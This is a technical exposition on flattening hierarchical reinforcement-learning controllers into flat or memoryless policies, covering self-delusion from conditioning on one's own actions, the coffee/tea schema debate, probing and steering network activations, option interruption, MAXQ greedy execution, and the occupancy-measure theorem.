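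With deterministic options, forcing can make the update undefined. If an operator drives the original shuttle left out of M while it is on its way to B, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, because the only option that could be running never moves left there. A controller with a stored label sets off for B again, but the designer of a belief policy has to add a rule for histories that the original could never have produced.

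Whether the policy should change course depends on why someone intervened. A person who twice steers a delivery robot towards the other door may well be showing it where to go. In that case, the forced actions are evidence of what the person wants.

### When a policy's own actions mislead it

The difference between an action as evidence and an action imposed from outside also matters when nobody interferes with the policy. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study models that predict an expert's next action from the history and are then used to act in the expert's place. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it. A model of the expert lacks that knowledge, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. If the model then conditions on its own choice, it predicts the prize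 with certainty, because the expert in its data was always right. They call this a self-delusion.

To correct it, they treat the model's action as an intervention, written $do(a)$. For a hidden fact $\theta$, such as the prize's location, and an observation $x$ after the action, the two updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,x)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),x)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta,a).$$

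The intervention removes the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, just as skipping step 2 does for a forced action. In the box example, the predicted chance of a prize is then 1/2, which is correct.

A second example has five slot-machine arms, one of them better than the rest. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its pull as an intervention, its belief that arm 3 is best correctly falls from 0.2 to 0.077. If it counts the pull as evidence, the belief rises to 0.333, because the expert's preference for the best arm outweighs the loss. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with three runs of each kind, too few to be more than an illustration. Over 20 rounds, two of the three models that conditioned on their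 own actions kept returning to a wrong arm, while all three that intervened came to favour the best one.

In the one-state example, the belief policy should count its own actions as evidence. Otherwise the belief would stay at 0.5, and the policy would choose between left and right at random forever. The hidden variable there is a choice that the hierarchical controller made for itself, and it influences only the controller's actions, so conditioning on past actions keeps later actions consistent with earlier ones. The prize's location is different because it is a fact about the world that influences both the expert's action and its outcome, so the policy should not count its own actions as evidence of it.

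A flattened controller is prone to delusion when the upper level had information that the flat policy lacks. Suppose the upper level of a taxi controller receives the passenger's destination but the flat copy does not. The copy picks a direction at random at the first junction, then treats its own turn as evidence of where the passenger wants to go. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem disappears when there are no hidden common causes and shrinks when the observations reveal the hidden information.

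Recorded demonstrations alone don't generally allow a learner to avoid this problem. In the proposed method, the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action the expert would have taken at each step.

### Coffee, tea and the dispute over schemas

A network trained to predict a hierarchical controller's next action minimizes its average log-loss when its predictions equal $\Pr(a_t\mid h_t)$, the belief policy's action probabilities. Good training therefore pushes the network towards a flat copy of the controller, even though it is never given the options' names. Whether the network also comes to contain something that functions as a name for each option is an empirical question, and psychologists argued over a version of it two decades ago.

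In the traditional view, people carry out routines such as making coffee using schemas, units of knowledge that each represent one part of the routine and are arranged in a hierarchy. In Cooper and Shallice's 2000 computer model, a unit for making coffee activates units for subtasks such as adding sugar, and these activate single actions. Units above the lowest level stay active until all their subgoals are complete, much as in call-and-return execution.

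Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a recurrent network with no such units. Its input described the object in view and the object in hand, and its output was a single action, such as looking at the spoon, picking it up or pouring. The activity of its 50 hidden units fed back into them at the next step and was the network's only memory. They trained it on four versions of a coffee task, which differed in whether sugar or cream came first and whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl, and on two versions of a tea task with the same sugar subtasks. The coffee version they list has 37 steps, and the tea version has 20.

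No Markov policy over the current observation can always choose the right next action when making coffee or tea, because the same observation can require different actions. When the agent sees a cup of brown liquid and is holding a spoon, it may need to stir, look for the sugar, look for the cream, or put the spoon down before drinking. The choice depends on whether the drink is coffee or tea and which steps are complete, and sugar leaves no visible trace in the cup.

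After 20,000 passes through the training set, the network made no errors in 300 test runs. In 100 of these runs it received no instruction about which drink to make, and it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. The simulation always executed the most active output, so the variety came from the hidden units' random initial activity. This is closer to a stored label than to a belief policy, because the random choice comes first and the actions follow from it.

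The network also reproduced the sequences but not their frequencies. Training presented all four coffee sequences equally often, but when instructed to make coffee, the network added sugar before cream in 72 of 100 runs. It is therefore not trajectory-equivalent to a controller that picks among the sequences evenly.

Botvinick and Plaut plotted the network's hidden activity in two dimensions to see how it kept track of context. When the network added sugar to coffee and when it added sugar to tea, the activity followed paths of the same shape, which reflected the shared subtask. The paths were slightly shifted from each other, and this shift preserved which drink was in progress. Random noise in the feedback connections led to errors that resembled everyday slips and the errors of patients with apraxia, a disorder of purposeful action that can follow brain damage.

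Botvinick and Plaut also raise a problem for hierarchical models. A waiter has three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A schema model with one unit for adding sugar can't vary the amount, while a model with a separate unit for each variant doesn't represent how much the variants share. A retrained version of their network learned all three without errors and used similar hidden activity for the steps in common. The problem is less severe for the controllers discussed here, since a MAXQ subtask could take the number of spoonfuls as a parameter. Botvinick and Plaut also concede that hierarchical models can be extended to handle some context.

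Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* with arguments and further simulations comparing the two models. They took Botvinick and Plaut to be claiming that schemas and goals are mere by-products in routine behaviour. They reported theoretical and empirical problems with the network and concluded that explicit schemas and goals must play a causal role. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental matters of theory in several of these arguments.

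*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the network's training regime is implausible and that the network can't account for goal-directed behaviour, and proposes reinforcement learning to address both problems. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, kept a recurrent network but connected it to deliberate control. In two experiments described in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted a routine to changed circumstances quite easily, which is hard to explain if they had learned only which step usually follows which.

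Botvinick and Plaut were right that a system without schema units can perform a hierarchical routine. The theory of flattening shows that enough memory of the right kind always suffices, so flawless performance is not evidence of how people perform the routine. The objection about flexibility is stronger because it concerns situations outside the training routines, where a flat copy may do anything. If the sugar bowl is missing, a system with an explicit goal of sweetening the coffee has some basis for choosing a new action.

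### What decoding can show and what takes an intervention

The plots of hidden activity can't settle the two sides' disagreement about causes. They show that the activity differs between coffee and tea, so an observer could read the current task from it. Researchers now often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but not that the network's later computations use it. For example, a shuttle on the circular track could store its destination in memory, where a probe would always find it, even if erasing it would not change the shuttle's moves.

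Testing whether a stored variable affects behaviour requires changing it and watching the actions. Botvinick and Plaut did this by adding noise to the hidden activity, and the resulting errors show that the activity as a whole guides behaviour. The noise was too crude to show which part of the activity represents the task.

Replacing the whole pattern of hidden activity would not be informative either. If we copied the hidden activity from a coffee run halfway through adding sugar into a tea run at the same step, the network would necessarily continue the coffee task, because the inputs at that step are identical and nothing else in the network differs. An informative test would replace only the small part of the activity that distinguishes coffee from tea and check that the rest of the sugar subtask continues as before.

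### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues combined decoding with targeted interventions. They trained networks on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order, to predict the next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards and no mention of the order or the current subgoal.

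In the first environment, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, and a subgoal is a fixed pair of cells to visit one after the other. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", crosses a 4-by-4 grid with four coloured cells, and the policy sets the torques of its eight joints. The network was a transformer in the first environment and a modern recurrent network in the second.

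For the grid, the researchers then used linear probes to predict the current subgoal from the transformer's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer modifies and passes to the next. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Even a perfect observer would often be wrong, because an agent on its way to red may take the same first steps as one on its way to green. Stronger evidence is that the probes' probability for the correct subgoal grew as the agent's actions revealed more about it, as a belief over options would.

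The researchers froze the network and trained one small linear map per subgoal. At every step, the map $U$ changes the residual stream $e$ at one chosen layer to $e+Ue$. When they switched these maps on in the right order, the networks completed longer sequences of subgoals, in orders absent from training, with a high success rate. This worked best near the middle layer. Towards the output, the maps were less effective even though the subgoal was still easy to decode, so a probe alone would have been misleading about where to intervene.

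Maps for networks with longer original training generalised better to the new orders, which suggests that the maps relied on something in the network. This is evidence that they selected a skill the network already had instead of supplying the skill of walking to a subgoal, even though each map learned from examples of its subgoal.

### A learned switch

So far, the researchers had to supply the subgoal labels. They next trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to choose the maps itself. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers, and a switching unit outputs a value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The code in force is

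$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1},$$

and a further network turns $z_t$ into the map $U_t$. With $\beta_t$ near 0, the old code stays in force, and with $\beta_t$ near 1 the new one replaces it. This is the label update of a flattened option controller, with a continuous code in place of the option's name.

The metacontroller was trained on recordings to improve the frozen network's predictions while keeping its codes close to random noise. During training, the part that proposes codes received the entire recording, including the future, because the start of a walk often doesn't reveal its destination. The switching unit used only the past. The training objective had no term for rare or abrupt switching, but $\beta_t$ came to jump between values near 0 and 1, and the jumps coincided almost perfectly with the changes of subgoal. When the researchers trained both networks together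 instead of freezing the first, this structure disappeared, and for most settings the system switched only once, at the very beginning.

To test what the codes do, Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour and imposed them in other situations. Imposing a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. In the recordings, the ant never went to cell 1 directly after cell 0. The network did so in 10% of attempts on its own and in 24% with the code for cell 1 imposed. The codes therefore have a causal effect on behaviour in new situations, but they are far from controlling it reliably. The researchers note that the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts.

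### Reinforcement learning on the internal code

In the last experiment, the agents had to learn a new task from a single reward at the end of a complete sequence. In the grid, the task was to visit twelve cells, or six subgoals, and any wrong coloured cell ended the episode. None of the five transitions between these subgoals occurs in the sixteen training tasks, so a network that has learned to predict the experts should almost never make them. Sampling its actions one at a time succeeded about once in a million attempts. Standard fine-tuning, which strengthens actions that led to reward, failed because rewards were so rare.

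The alternative, *internal reinforcement learning*, treats the frozen network as part of the environment. A new policy picks a code, which stays in force until the switching unit triggers a new choice. This makes the search space much smaller. An agent that picked one of the four subgoals at random six times and reliably reached each one would complete the sequence, on average, once in 4,096 attempts.

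Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. For the ant, this rate is relative to experts who succeeded in only 70% of attempts. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. They included an earlier hierarchical method called CompILE, the system with both networks trained together, and a version that had to pick a new code at every step. This last version started with a high success rate but did not improve. The curves show medians over 30 runs, from ten trained networks with three metacontrollers each.

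Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because they designed the tasks to have a clean hierarchical structure and used small networks. The metacontroller was also worse at finding the subgoals when the demonstrations were further from optimal.

The trained agent is again a controller that stores its choice. The frozen network alone resembles a belief policy, which explores by varying single actions and tends towards whatever the experts usually did next. The metacontroller lets the agent commit to a subgoal that no expert would have picked at that point. As with the earlier hierarchical systems, this is an advantage in learning.

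## Choosing the subtask afresh at every step

In polling execution, the controller starts again from the top of the hierarchy at every step, picks a subtask for the current state, takes one primitive action from it and discards the subtask. Unlike the flat policies described so far, it neither stores the upper level's choice nor infers it from the history. The resulting policy is Markov, but it usually behaves differently from the original hierarchical policy.

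### Why polling leaves nothing to remember

If the upper level is deterministic, the subtask is a function of the current state. If it is random, the controller redraws the subtask from $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$. In both cases the action probabilities depend only on the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_o\mu(o\mid s)\,\pi_o(a\mid s).$$

This is the earlier formula for options that end after one step, because polling is equivalent to setting $\beta_o=1$ everywhere. In a deeper hierarchy, the controller rebuilds the whole call stack from the state at every step.

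Polling needs a choice of subtask in every state, whereas call-and-return execution needs one only where a subtask can start or end. The shuttle's policy over options covers A and B but not M, so the designer must add a choice for M. If that choice is always "to B", the shuttle goes back and forth between M and B and never returns to A. If it is a coin toss, the shuttle still visits both ends, but a trip from A to B takes four steps on average instead of two.

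The same formula applies to subgoals. Suppose a high-level policy $\pi_{\text{high}}(w\mid s,g)$ proposes a subgoal $w$ on the way to a final goal $g$, and a low-level policy $\pi_{\text{low}}(a\mid s,w)$ picks the action. In Relay Policy Learning, a system of this kind that Klissarov and colleagues describe, each subgoal stays in force for 30 steps, so an exact flat copy generally needs the subgoal and a clock. If the system instead draws a new subgoal at every step, the flat policy is

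$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\sum_w\pi_{\text{low}}(a\mid s,w)\,\pi_{\text{high}}(w\mid s,g).$$

This is exact for whole trajectories as well as single actions. The probability of a sequence of actions is a sum over all sequences of subgoals $w_0,\dots,w_T$, and since each subgoal affects only one action, the sum splits into a product with one factor per step:

$$\sum_{w_0,\dots,w_T}\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_{\text{low}}(a_t\mid s_t,w_t)\,\pi_{\text{high}}(w_t\mid s_t,g)=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g).$$

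If the controller keeps one subgoal for several steps, that subgoal appears in several factors and the sum no longer splits this way. This is why, in the earlier example with one state and two options, a controller that keeps its first option goes left three times in a row about twice as often as one that redraws its option at every step.

A program can get the same action probabilities without computing the sum by drawing a subgoal, drawing an action for it and discarding the subgoal. Averaging the subgoals themselves would be a mistake because, for example, the midpoint between two doors may be a wall.

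Conversely, *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* points out that this two-level form can represent any flat Markov policy, since the high-level policy can always pick the final goal $g$ as the subgoal.

### The interruption theorem

Choosing again can improve a controller if it abandons a subtask only for something better. Let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the expected return from continuing option $o$ in state $s$ until it ends and then following $\mu$. Let $V^\mu(s)=\sum_q\mu(q\mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,q)$ be the expected return from making a fresh choice in $s$. Sutton and colleagues consider a controller that ends the running option whenever

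$$Q^\mu(s,o)<V^\mu(s).$$

Their interruption theorem states that the new controller's value is at least $V^\mu(s)$ in every state $s$, and strictly higher if the controller has some chance of interrupting an option when it starts from $s$.

To see why, suppose the controller may interrupt only the first option it picks and afterwards follows the original rules. It behaves like the original until it reaches a state where it interrupts. From there, the original's expected return is $Q^\mu(s,o)$, while the new controller's is $V^\mu(s)$, which is higher. Allowing interruptions in the first option therefore can't lower the value. The same argument applies to the second option, the third and so on, and in the limit the controller can interrupt every option.

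In their first experiment, an agent crosses a plane in moves of length 0.01, with a reward of −1 per move. Seven controllers each lead straight to a landmark from anywhere within a certain distance of it, and one landmark is the goal. The best plan that runs each controller to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent can switch controllers before reaching a landmark, and it takes 474 steps. The optimal policy over primitive actions takes 425. Interruption removes 72% of the steps in excess of that optimum, using the values from the original plan.

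In the second experiment, the agent must move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings the mass to rest at 1, and the other brings it to rest at 2 from any position beyond 0.5. If the agent runs each controller to completion, the mass slows almost to a stop at 1 and has to speed up again, and the task takes over 200 steps. With interruption, the agent can switch controllers while the mass is still moving, and the task takes 121 steps.

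The method also works on much larger problems. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues plan flights for an aircraft that must observe several sites in changing weather and return before its fuel runs out. A discretised version has about 24.3 billion pairs of state and primitive action, too many for ordinary dynamic programming. Using options that fly to a site or back to base reduces the planning problem to 874,800 elements. Over 100 simulated missions, the plan earned significantly more reward with interruption than without it. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the theorem to agents that maximise reward per time step.

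The 1999 theorem covers one round of improvement, using values computed for the original controller. *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)* (Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2014) gives conditions under which repeated rounds converge to an optimum.

### When interruption still needs memory

A controller that interrupts only some options may still have to remember which one is running. Suppose $\mu$ picks among three options in state $s$ with equal probability, and their values are 10, 8 and 3. A fresh choice is worth 7 on average, so the rule interrupts the option worth 3 but lets the other two continue. If those two choose different actions in $s$, the next action depends on which one the controller was following. The theorem also holds when the designer interrupts in only some of the states where it would help, and the controller may then have even more to remember.

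If $\mu$ always picks the option with the highest value, $V^\mu(s)$ equals that value. A controller that interrupts wherever the rule allows then always runs a best option for the current state. Unless options tie for the highest value, the state determines the option, so the flat policy is Markov. Sutton and colleagues describe this extreme case, in which the controller switches to the highest-valued option at every step. The options still matter because planning with them produces the values used to make each choice.

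Redrawing the option from a random $\mu$ at every step has no such guarantee, because it ends good options as readily as bad ones. If the task is to reach B, the shuttle in M should continue with "to B", but choosing by coin toss turns it around half the time.

### Polling a MAXQ hierarchy

Dietterich gives two ways to run a learned MAXQ hierarchy without its call stack. One uses the hierarchy only to compute the value of each state under the hierarchical policy $\pi$. At every step, the agent looks one primitive action ahead and picks

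$$\pi^{g}(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big).$$

This *one-step lookahead* requires a model of the environment's transitions and rewards. Dietterich's Corollary 3 guarantees that if $\pi$ is not optimal, the new policy is strictly better in at least one state, though it may still not be optimal. The agent can't simply repeat the procedure with the MAXQ hierarchy, because the improved policy is unlikely to fit the hierarchy, and MAXQ can't represent its values if it doesn't.

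The other way, *hierarchical greedy execution*, needs no model. MAXQ stores values in parts, as in the ten-step taxi trip, so in each state the agent can add up the parts along every path from Root to a primitive action. It executes the action at the end of the path with the highest total, then searches again in the next state.

Theorem 5 guarantees that this policy's value is at least that of the original in every state. The policy may still miss a possible improvement, because the hierarchy may exclude the helpful action. In the taxi hierarchy, for example, Navigate can't call *pickup*. Neither method is always better, but Dietterich expects hierarchical greedy execution to be better in general. Lookahead changes one primitive action at a time, whereas a new choice near Root can replace a whole subtask.

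With a fixed rule for breaking ties, both methods give Markov policies. If the taxi's passenger changes destination from B to G, an agent that searches again at every step immediately drives towards G and avoids the stack-based controller's detour.

Polling requires more learning than call-and-return execution. Under call-and-return, the agent needs a subtask's values only in states where that subtask's policy makes a choice, but a polling agent may need them in any state. For example, Put usually starts just after the taxi has picked up the passenger at one of the four marked squares, so the agent learns the value of *putdown* well only there. Dietterich warns that if the agent trains with the stack and then switches abruptly to greedy execution, the results will be "quite bad".

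Polling from the start doesn't work either, because training the upper levels requires observing where complete subtasks end. Dietterich therefore returns control to Root after at most $L$ primitive actions and gradually reduces $L$ to 1. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) addresses a similar conflict by letting the agent learn about options with one termination condition while it acts with another.

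Dietterich tested greedy execution on the taxi task with the changing destination and unreliable moves. He started with $L=500$ and reduced it by 10 per trial. Performance dropped temporarily as the agent reached states where it had learned little, but it still matched the best hierarchical policy sooner than an agent that always ran subtasks to completion. It then surpassed that policy and reached optimal performance.

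The second test used Leslie Kaelbling's 10-by-10 maze with landmarks. Her method divides the maze into regions, one around each landmark, and picks a new target whenever the agent enters another region. The agent uses landmarks to steer but rarely visits them. In one example, the estimated route through the landmarks takes 18 moves, while the shortest path takes 10. On average, MAXQ with greedy execution reached the goal in about one move fewer than MAXQ with complete subtasks, and flat Q-learning eventually took about one move fewer still.

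### What polling can lose

Polling replaces the original behaviour with another, often better one. The agent in the landmark task no longer visits the landmarks, which is an improvement if only travel time counts. If a security robot has to check a door at each landmark and the reward doesn't include these checks, the robot fails at its job by taking the shorter route.

The guarantees also assume accurate values. Suppose a corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with an exit at each end. Each step costs 1, and the agent can follow "go left" or "go right" until it leaves. From cell 2 the left exit is 2 steps away and the right exit 3, while from cell 3 these distances are reversed. Now suppose each estimate is off by 0.6:

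| Cell | True cost of left | True cost of right | Estimated cost of left | Estimated cost of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

A polling agent moves right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, so it never leaves. An agent that commits to its first choice in cell 2 goes right and leaves after three steps, one more than necessary. Commitment helps here because the agent acts on the faulty comparison only once.

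During learning, interruption can also do worse than polling. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, study an agent that picks options optimistically, so it tries uncertain ones, but interrupts them based on its plain value estimates. The agent can then keep running an option that looks good so far instead of trying a better one. In their two-option example, the reward lost after $T$ steps, compared with always choosing the best option, is at least $(T-2)/64$. An agent that chooses afresh at every step loses at most about $64\ln T+2$. After a million steps, the interrupting agent has lost at least 15,600, compared with at most about 890 for the agent that chooses afresh.

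This doesn't contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes known values for a fixed controller. Liu and Jing also give a case where the blocking helps because the untried option really is worse.

Choosing a subtask can take effort. In the landmark task, the plan without interruption chooses at most seven times, since it has no reason to visit a landmark twice. If each choice takes as much effort as 0.3 steps, the plan's total is at most the equivalent of $600+7\times0.3=602.1$ steps. An agent that chooses at every one of its 474 steps has a total of $474\times1.3=616.2$, so running each controller to its end is better in this case.

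### Why learned options shrink to single steps

Many agents that learn their own options end up polling. The option-critic, introduced by Bacon, Harb and Precup, learns the options' internal policies and termination conditions together by adjusting them to increase the return. It lowers the probability of ending option $o$ in state $s$ when the *advantage* $A(s,o)=Q(s,o)-V(s)$ is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative. Liu and Jing note that if $V(s)$ is the value of the best option, the advantage is never positive. Learning can then make an option more likely to end, but never less likely.

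More generally, *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) observes that options trained only for return tend to disappear, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally. The objective therefore doesn't reward the agent for keeping options long.

Harb and colleagues found that, in Atari games, the average probability of terminating an option quickly rose to 100% when they did nothing to prevent it. Each option then lasted one step, so an exact flat copy of the policy would not have to store which option was running.

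Liu and Jing tested whether the length of options mattered for performance by forcing every option to end after one step. In a version of the four-room gridworld where each move costs 1, they measured the expected number of steps to the goal, capped at 1,000, over 350 training runs:

| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced to end at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
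| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Adding options helped about equally in both cases, so the benefit did not come from following an option for several steps. Liu and Jing attribute it to the extra options making up for a learning failure. In many states, an option's policy settled on an action that happened to look good early on and stopped trying others. With more options, it was less likely that all of them had settled on a bad action in the same state. When the agents also explored primitive actions during training, a single option that ended at every step needed only 36.5 steps.

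The results were more mixed when the only reward was for reaching the goal. In all five variants of the gridworld, learned termination did 12% to 24% better than forced termination when the agent had two options, but 11% to 37% worse when it had eight. These figures cover the last 100 training episodes and include the effects of exploration, whereas the table gives the results of frozen policies.

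Options can also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes option-critic agents in which one option does this and takes over the whole task. If the option is Markov and runs from the start of every episode, the flat policy is that option's internal policy and again needs no memory.

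### A cost for choosing again

To keep options from shrinking, Harb and colleagues rely on their penalty $\eta$ for ending an option, which they call a *deliberation cost*. It enters the learning rule as a margin, so that an option becomes more likely to end only if

$$V(s)-Q(s,o)>\eta.$$

A new choice must therefore be better by more than $\eta$. In the corridor, the estimated costs of the two directions differ by only 0.2. With a margin of 0.5, an agent that has started to go right keeps going right in cell 3 and leaves. But the margin also blocks worthwhile changes that would gain less than 0.5.

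Harb and colleagues tried nine settings of the cost on each of four Atari games. In some, the learning rule counted only the immediate cost of ending an option, and in others it also counted later ones. The final scores varied widely:

| Game | No deliberation cost | Lowest score with a cost | Highest score with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 | 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 700 | 8,700 |
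| Breakout | 395 | 182 | 430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 0 | 20,100 |

Several settings, including $\eta=0.02$ with only immediate costs, improved the score in all four games. But a poor setting could make the score much worse, and the right value of $\eta$ depends on the scale of a game's rewards.

*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains termination conditions for predictability instead of reward. In its experiments, this kept the options from all converging on the same policy, even though their policies were all trained on the same reward.

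In Amidar, where the player moves through a grid of paths, the agent without a deliberation cost changed options at every step. The agent with the cost kept one option along a path and ended it mainly at intersections. Between intersections, an exact flat copy of this second agent may again need to remember which option is running.

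## Matching the expected return with a memoryless policy

Polling gives a Markov policy whose return can be higher or lower than the original controller's. Another Markov policy has the same expected return as the original under every reward function on state-action pairs. In each state, it chooses each action with the original controller's average probability of choosing it there, where the average is over visits to that state and later visits are discounted.

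### The occupancy theorem

Take any history-dependent policy, a fixed distribution $p_0$ over starting states and a discount factor below 1. Let $d(s,a)$ be the policy's occupancy measure and $d(s)=\sum_a d(s,a)$ its expected discounted number of visits to $s$. Now define

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)}$$

wherever $d(s)>0$. In states that the original never visits, any choice will do. The theorem states that this Markov policy has the same occupancy measure as the original. Laroche and colleagues prove it for infinite state and action spaces too. For finite ones, RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the construction and leaves the algebra to the reader.

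A visit to $s'$ either happens at the start or follows some pair $(s,a)$ one step earlier. The next state depends only on that pair, so under any policy, with or without memory,

$$d(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

By the definition of $\pi$, we can replace $d(s,a)$ with $d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$:

$$d(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The visits $d^\pi(s)$ of the Markov policy satisfy the same equations, so it remains to show that these equations have only one solution. Let $\delta(s)=d(s)-d^\pi(s)$. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes $p_0$ and leaves

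$$\delta(s')=\gamma\sum_s\delta(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The transition probabilities out of each state add up to 1, so $\sum_{s'}|\delta(s')|\le\gamma\sum_s|\delta(s)|$. Since $\gamma<1$, this is possible only if every $\delta(s)$ is zero. The two policies therefore visit each state equally often, and multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the same occupancy for each state-action pair.

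### Matching every time step

An older version of the result matches more than discounted totals, but its policy needs a clock. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, call a rule memoryless if it depends only on the current state and the time. For any history-dependent policy with a given starting state, they define

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\Pr(A_t=a\mid S_t=s)$$

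and prove that this rule gives every state-action pair the same probability as the original at *every* time step.

The proof is by induction on time, and *Markovian Policy* (Mansour, 1999) also gives it. If the two policies have the same distribution over states at time $t$, they also have the same distribution over state-action pairs, because $\pi_t$ copies the action probabilities in each state. The environment's transition probabilities then give both policies the same distribution over states at time $t+1$.

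Since the match holds at each step separately, it doesn't depend on the discount factor. If the shuttle between A and B starts from A, conditioning on the time step reproduces its behavior exactly, because it is in M at odd times and moves right at times 1, 5, 9, … and left at times 3, 7, 11, …. But if it starts in A or B with equal probability, it is equally likely to be moving right or left at any odd time. The rule then chooses between right and left at random on every visit to M, and no longer reproduces the original trajectories.

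Derman and Strauch were interested in long-run frequencies, which Markov policies without a clock can't always match. Suppose an agent can stay at home or leave for good. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to leave at once or stay forever, it is at home in the long run with probability 1/2. A Markov policy without a clock has the same probability of leaving at every step the agent is at home. If this probability is zero, the agent always stays, and otherwise it is sure to leave eventually. A Markov policy with a clock can leave with probability 1/2 at time 0 and with probability zero after that.

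The discounted totals don't show this difference. With $\gamma=0.9$, the controller makes 5.5 discounted visits to home and leaves 0.5 times, so the occupancy theorem gives the memoryless policy a leaving probability of $0.5/5.5=1/11$ per step. Both then have the same totals, even though the controller stays at home forever in half of all runs and the memoryless policy always leaves eventually.

### The formula for options

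For a controller built from options, let $d(s,o)$ be the expected discounted number of times that option $o$ is running in state $s$. The option draws its action from $\pi_o(\cdot\mid s)$, so $d(s,a)=\sum_o d(s,o)\,\pi_o(a\mid s)$. Dividing by $d(s)$ gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_o d(o\mid s)\,\pi_o(a\mid s),\qquad d(o\mid s)=\frac{d(s,o)}{d(s)}.$$

Polling weights the same mixture by $\mu(o\mid s)$, and the policy that infers the running option from the history weights it by its current belief $b_t(o)$. The weight $d(o\mid s)$ is the average of those beliefs over all visits to $s$, with later visits discounted. This averaging preserves the expected return but removes the dependence between one visit and the next.

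To compute the weights, we can apply the equations from the proof to pairs of state and option:

$$d(s',o')=p_0(s')\,\mu(o'\mid s')+\gamma\sum_{s,o}d(s,o)\sum_a\pi_o(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\kappa(o'\mid s',o).$$

This is a linear system with one unknown per pair. The Markov copy therefore depends on the environment's transition probabilities, unlike the flat controller that stores the option's name. If those probabilities change, the system must be solved again. Call stacks and feudal goals with clocks can replace $o$, but the system grows with the number of stacks.

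### The numbers for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's only possible move in an end cell is back to M. The copy then has a single probability to choose, that of moving right in M. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start in A, the original moves right in M at times 1, 5, 9 and so on, and left two steps after each of these. Each left move therefore counts $0.9^2=0.81$ times as much as the right move before it, and the copy moves right with probability

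$$\frac{1}{1+0.81}\approx0.5525.$$

The original is in A at times 0, 4, 8 and so on, which gives $1/(1-0.9^4)\approx2.91$ discounted visits. The other totals follow in the same way, and the original and the copy share all of them:

| Start | Probability of right in M | Visits to A | Visits to M | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5525 | 2.91 | 4.74 | 2.36 |
| B | 0.4475 | 2.36 | 4.74 | 2.91 |
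| A or B, equally likely | 0.5 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 2.63 |

The copy behaves quite differently from the original. Starting from A, the original always moves right on its first visit to M and left on its second, while the copy does this with probability $0.5525\times0.4475\approx0.247$.

Each start needs its own memoryless copy of the original policy. RL Theory points this out and includes an exercise to find a policy with memory whose values no single memoryless policy can match from every state. The shuttle is such a policy. Suppose it earns 1 for each step in A. Under any Markov policy, starting in A is worth exactly 1 more than starting in B, because the shuttle earns 1 immediately in A and moves to M next from either state. For the original, the difference is only $2.91-2.36=0.55$, because its start also determines when it next reaches A. The copy built for A therefore earns 1.91 when started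 in B, while the original earns 2.36.

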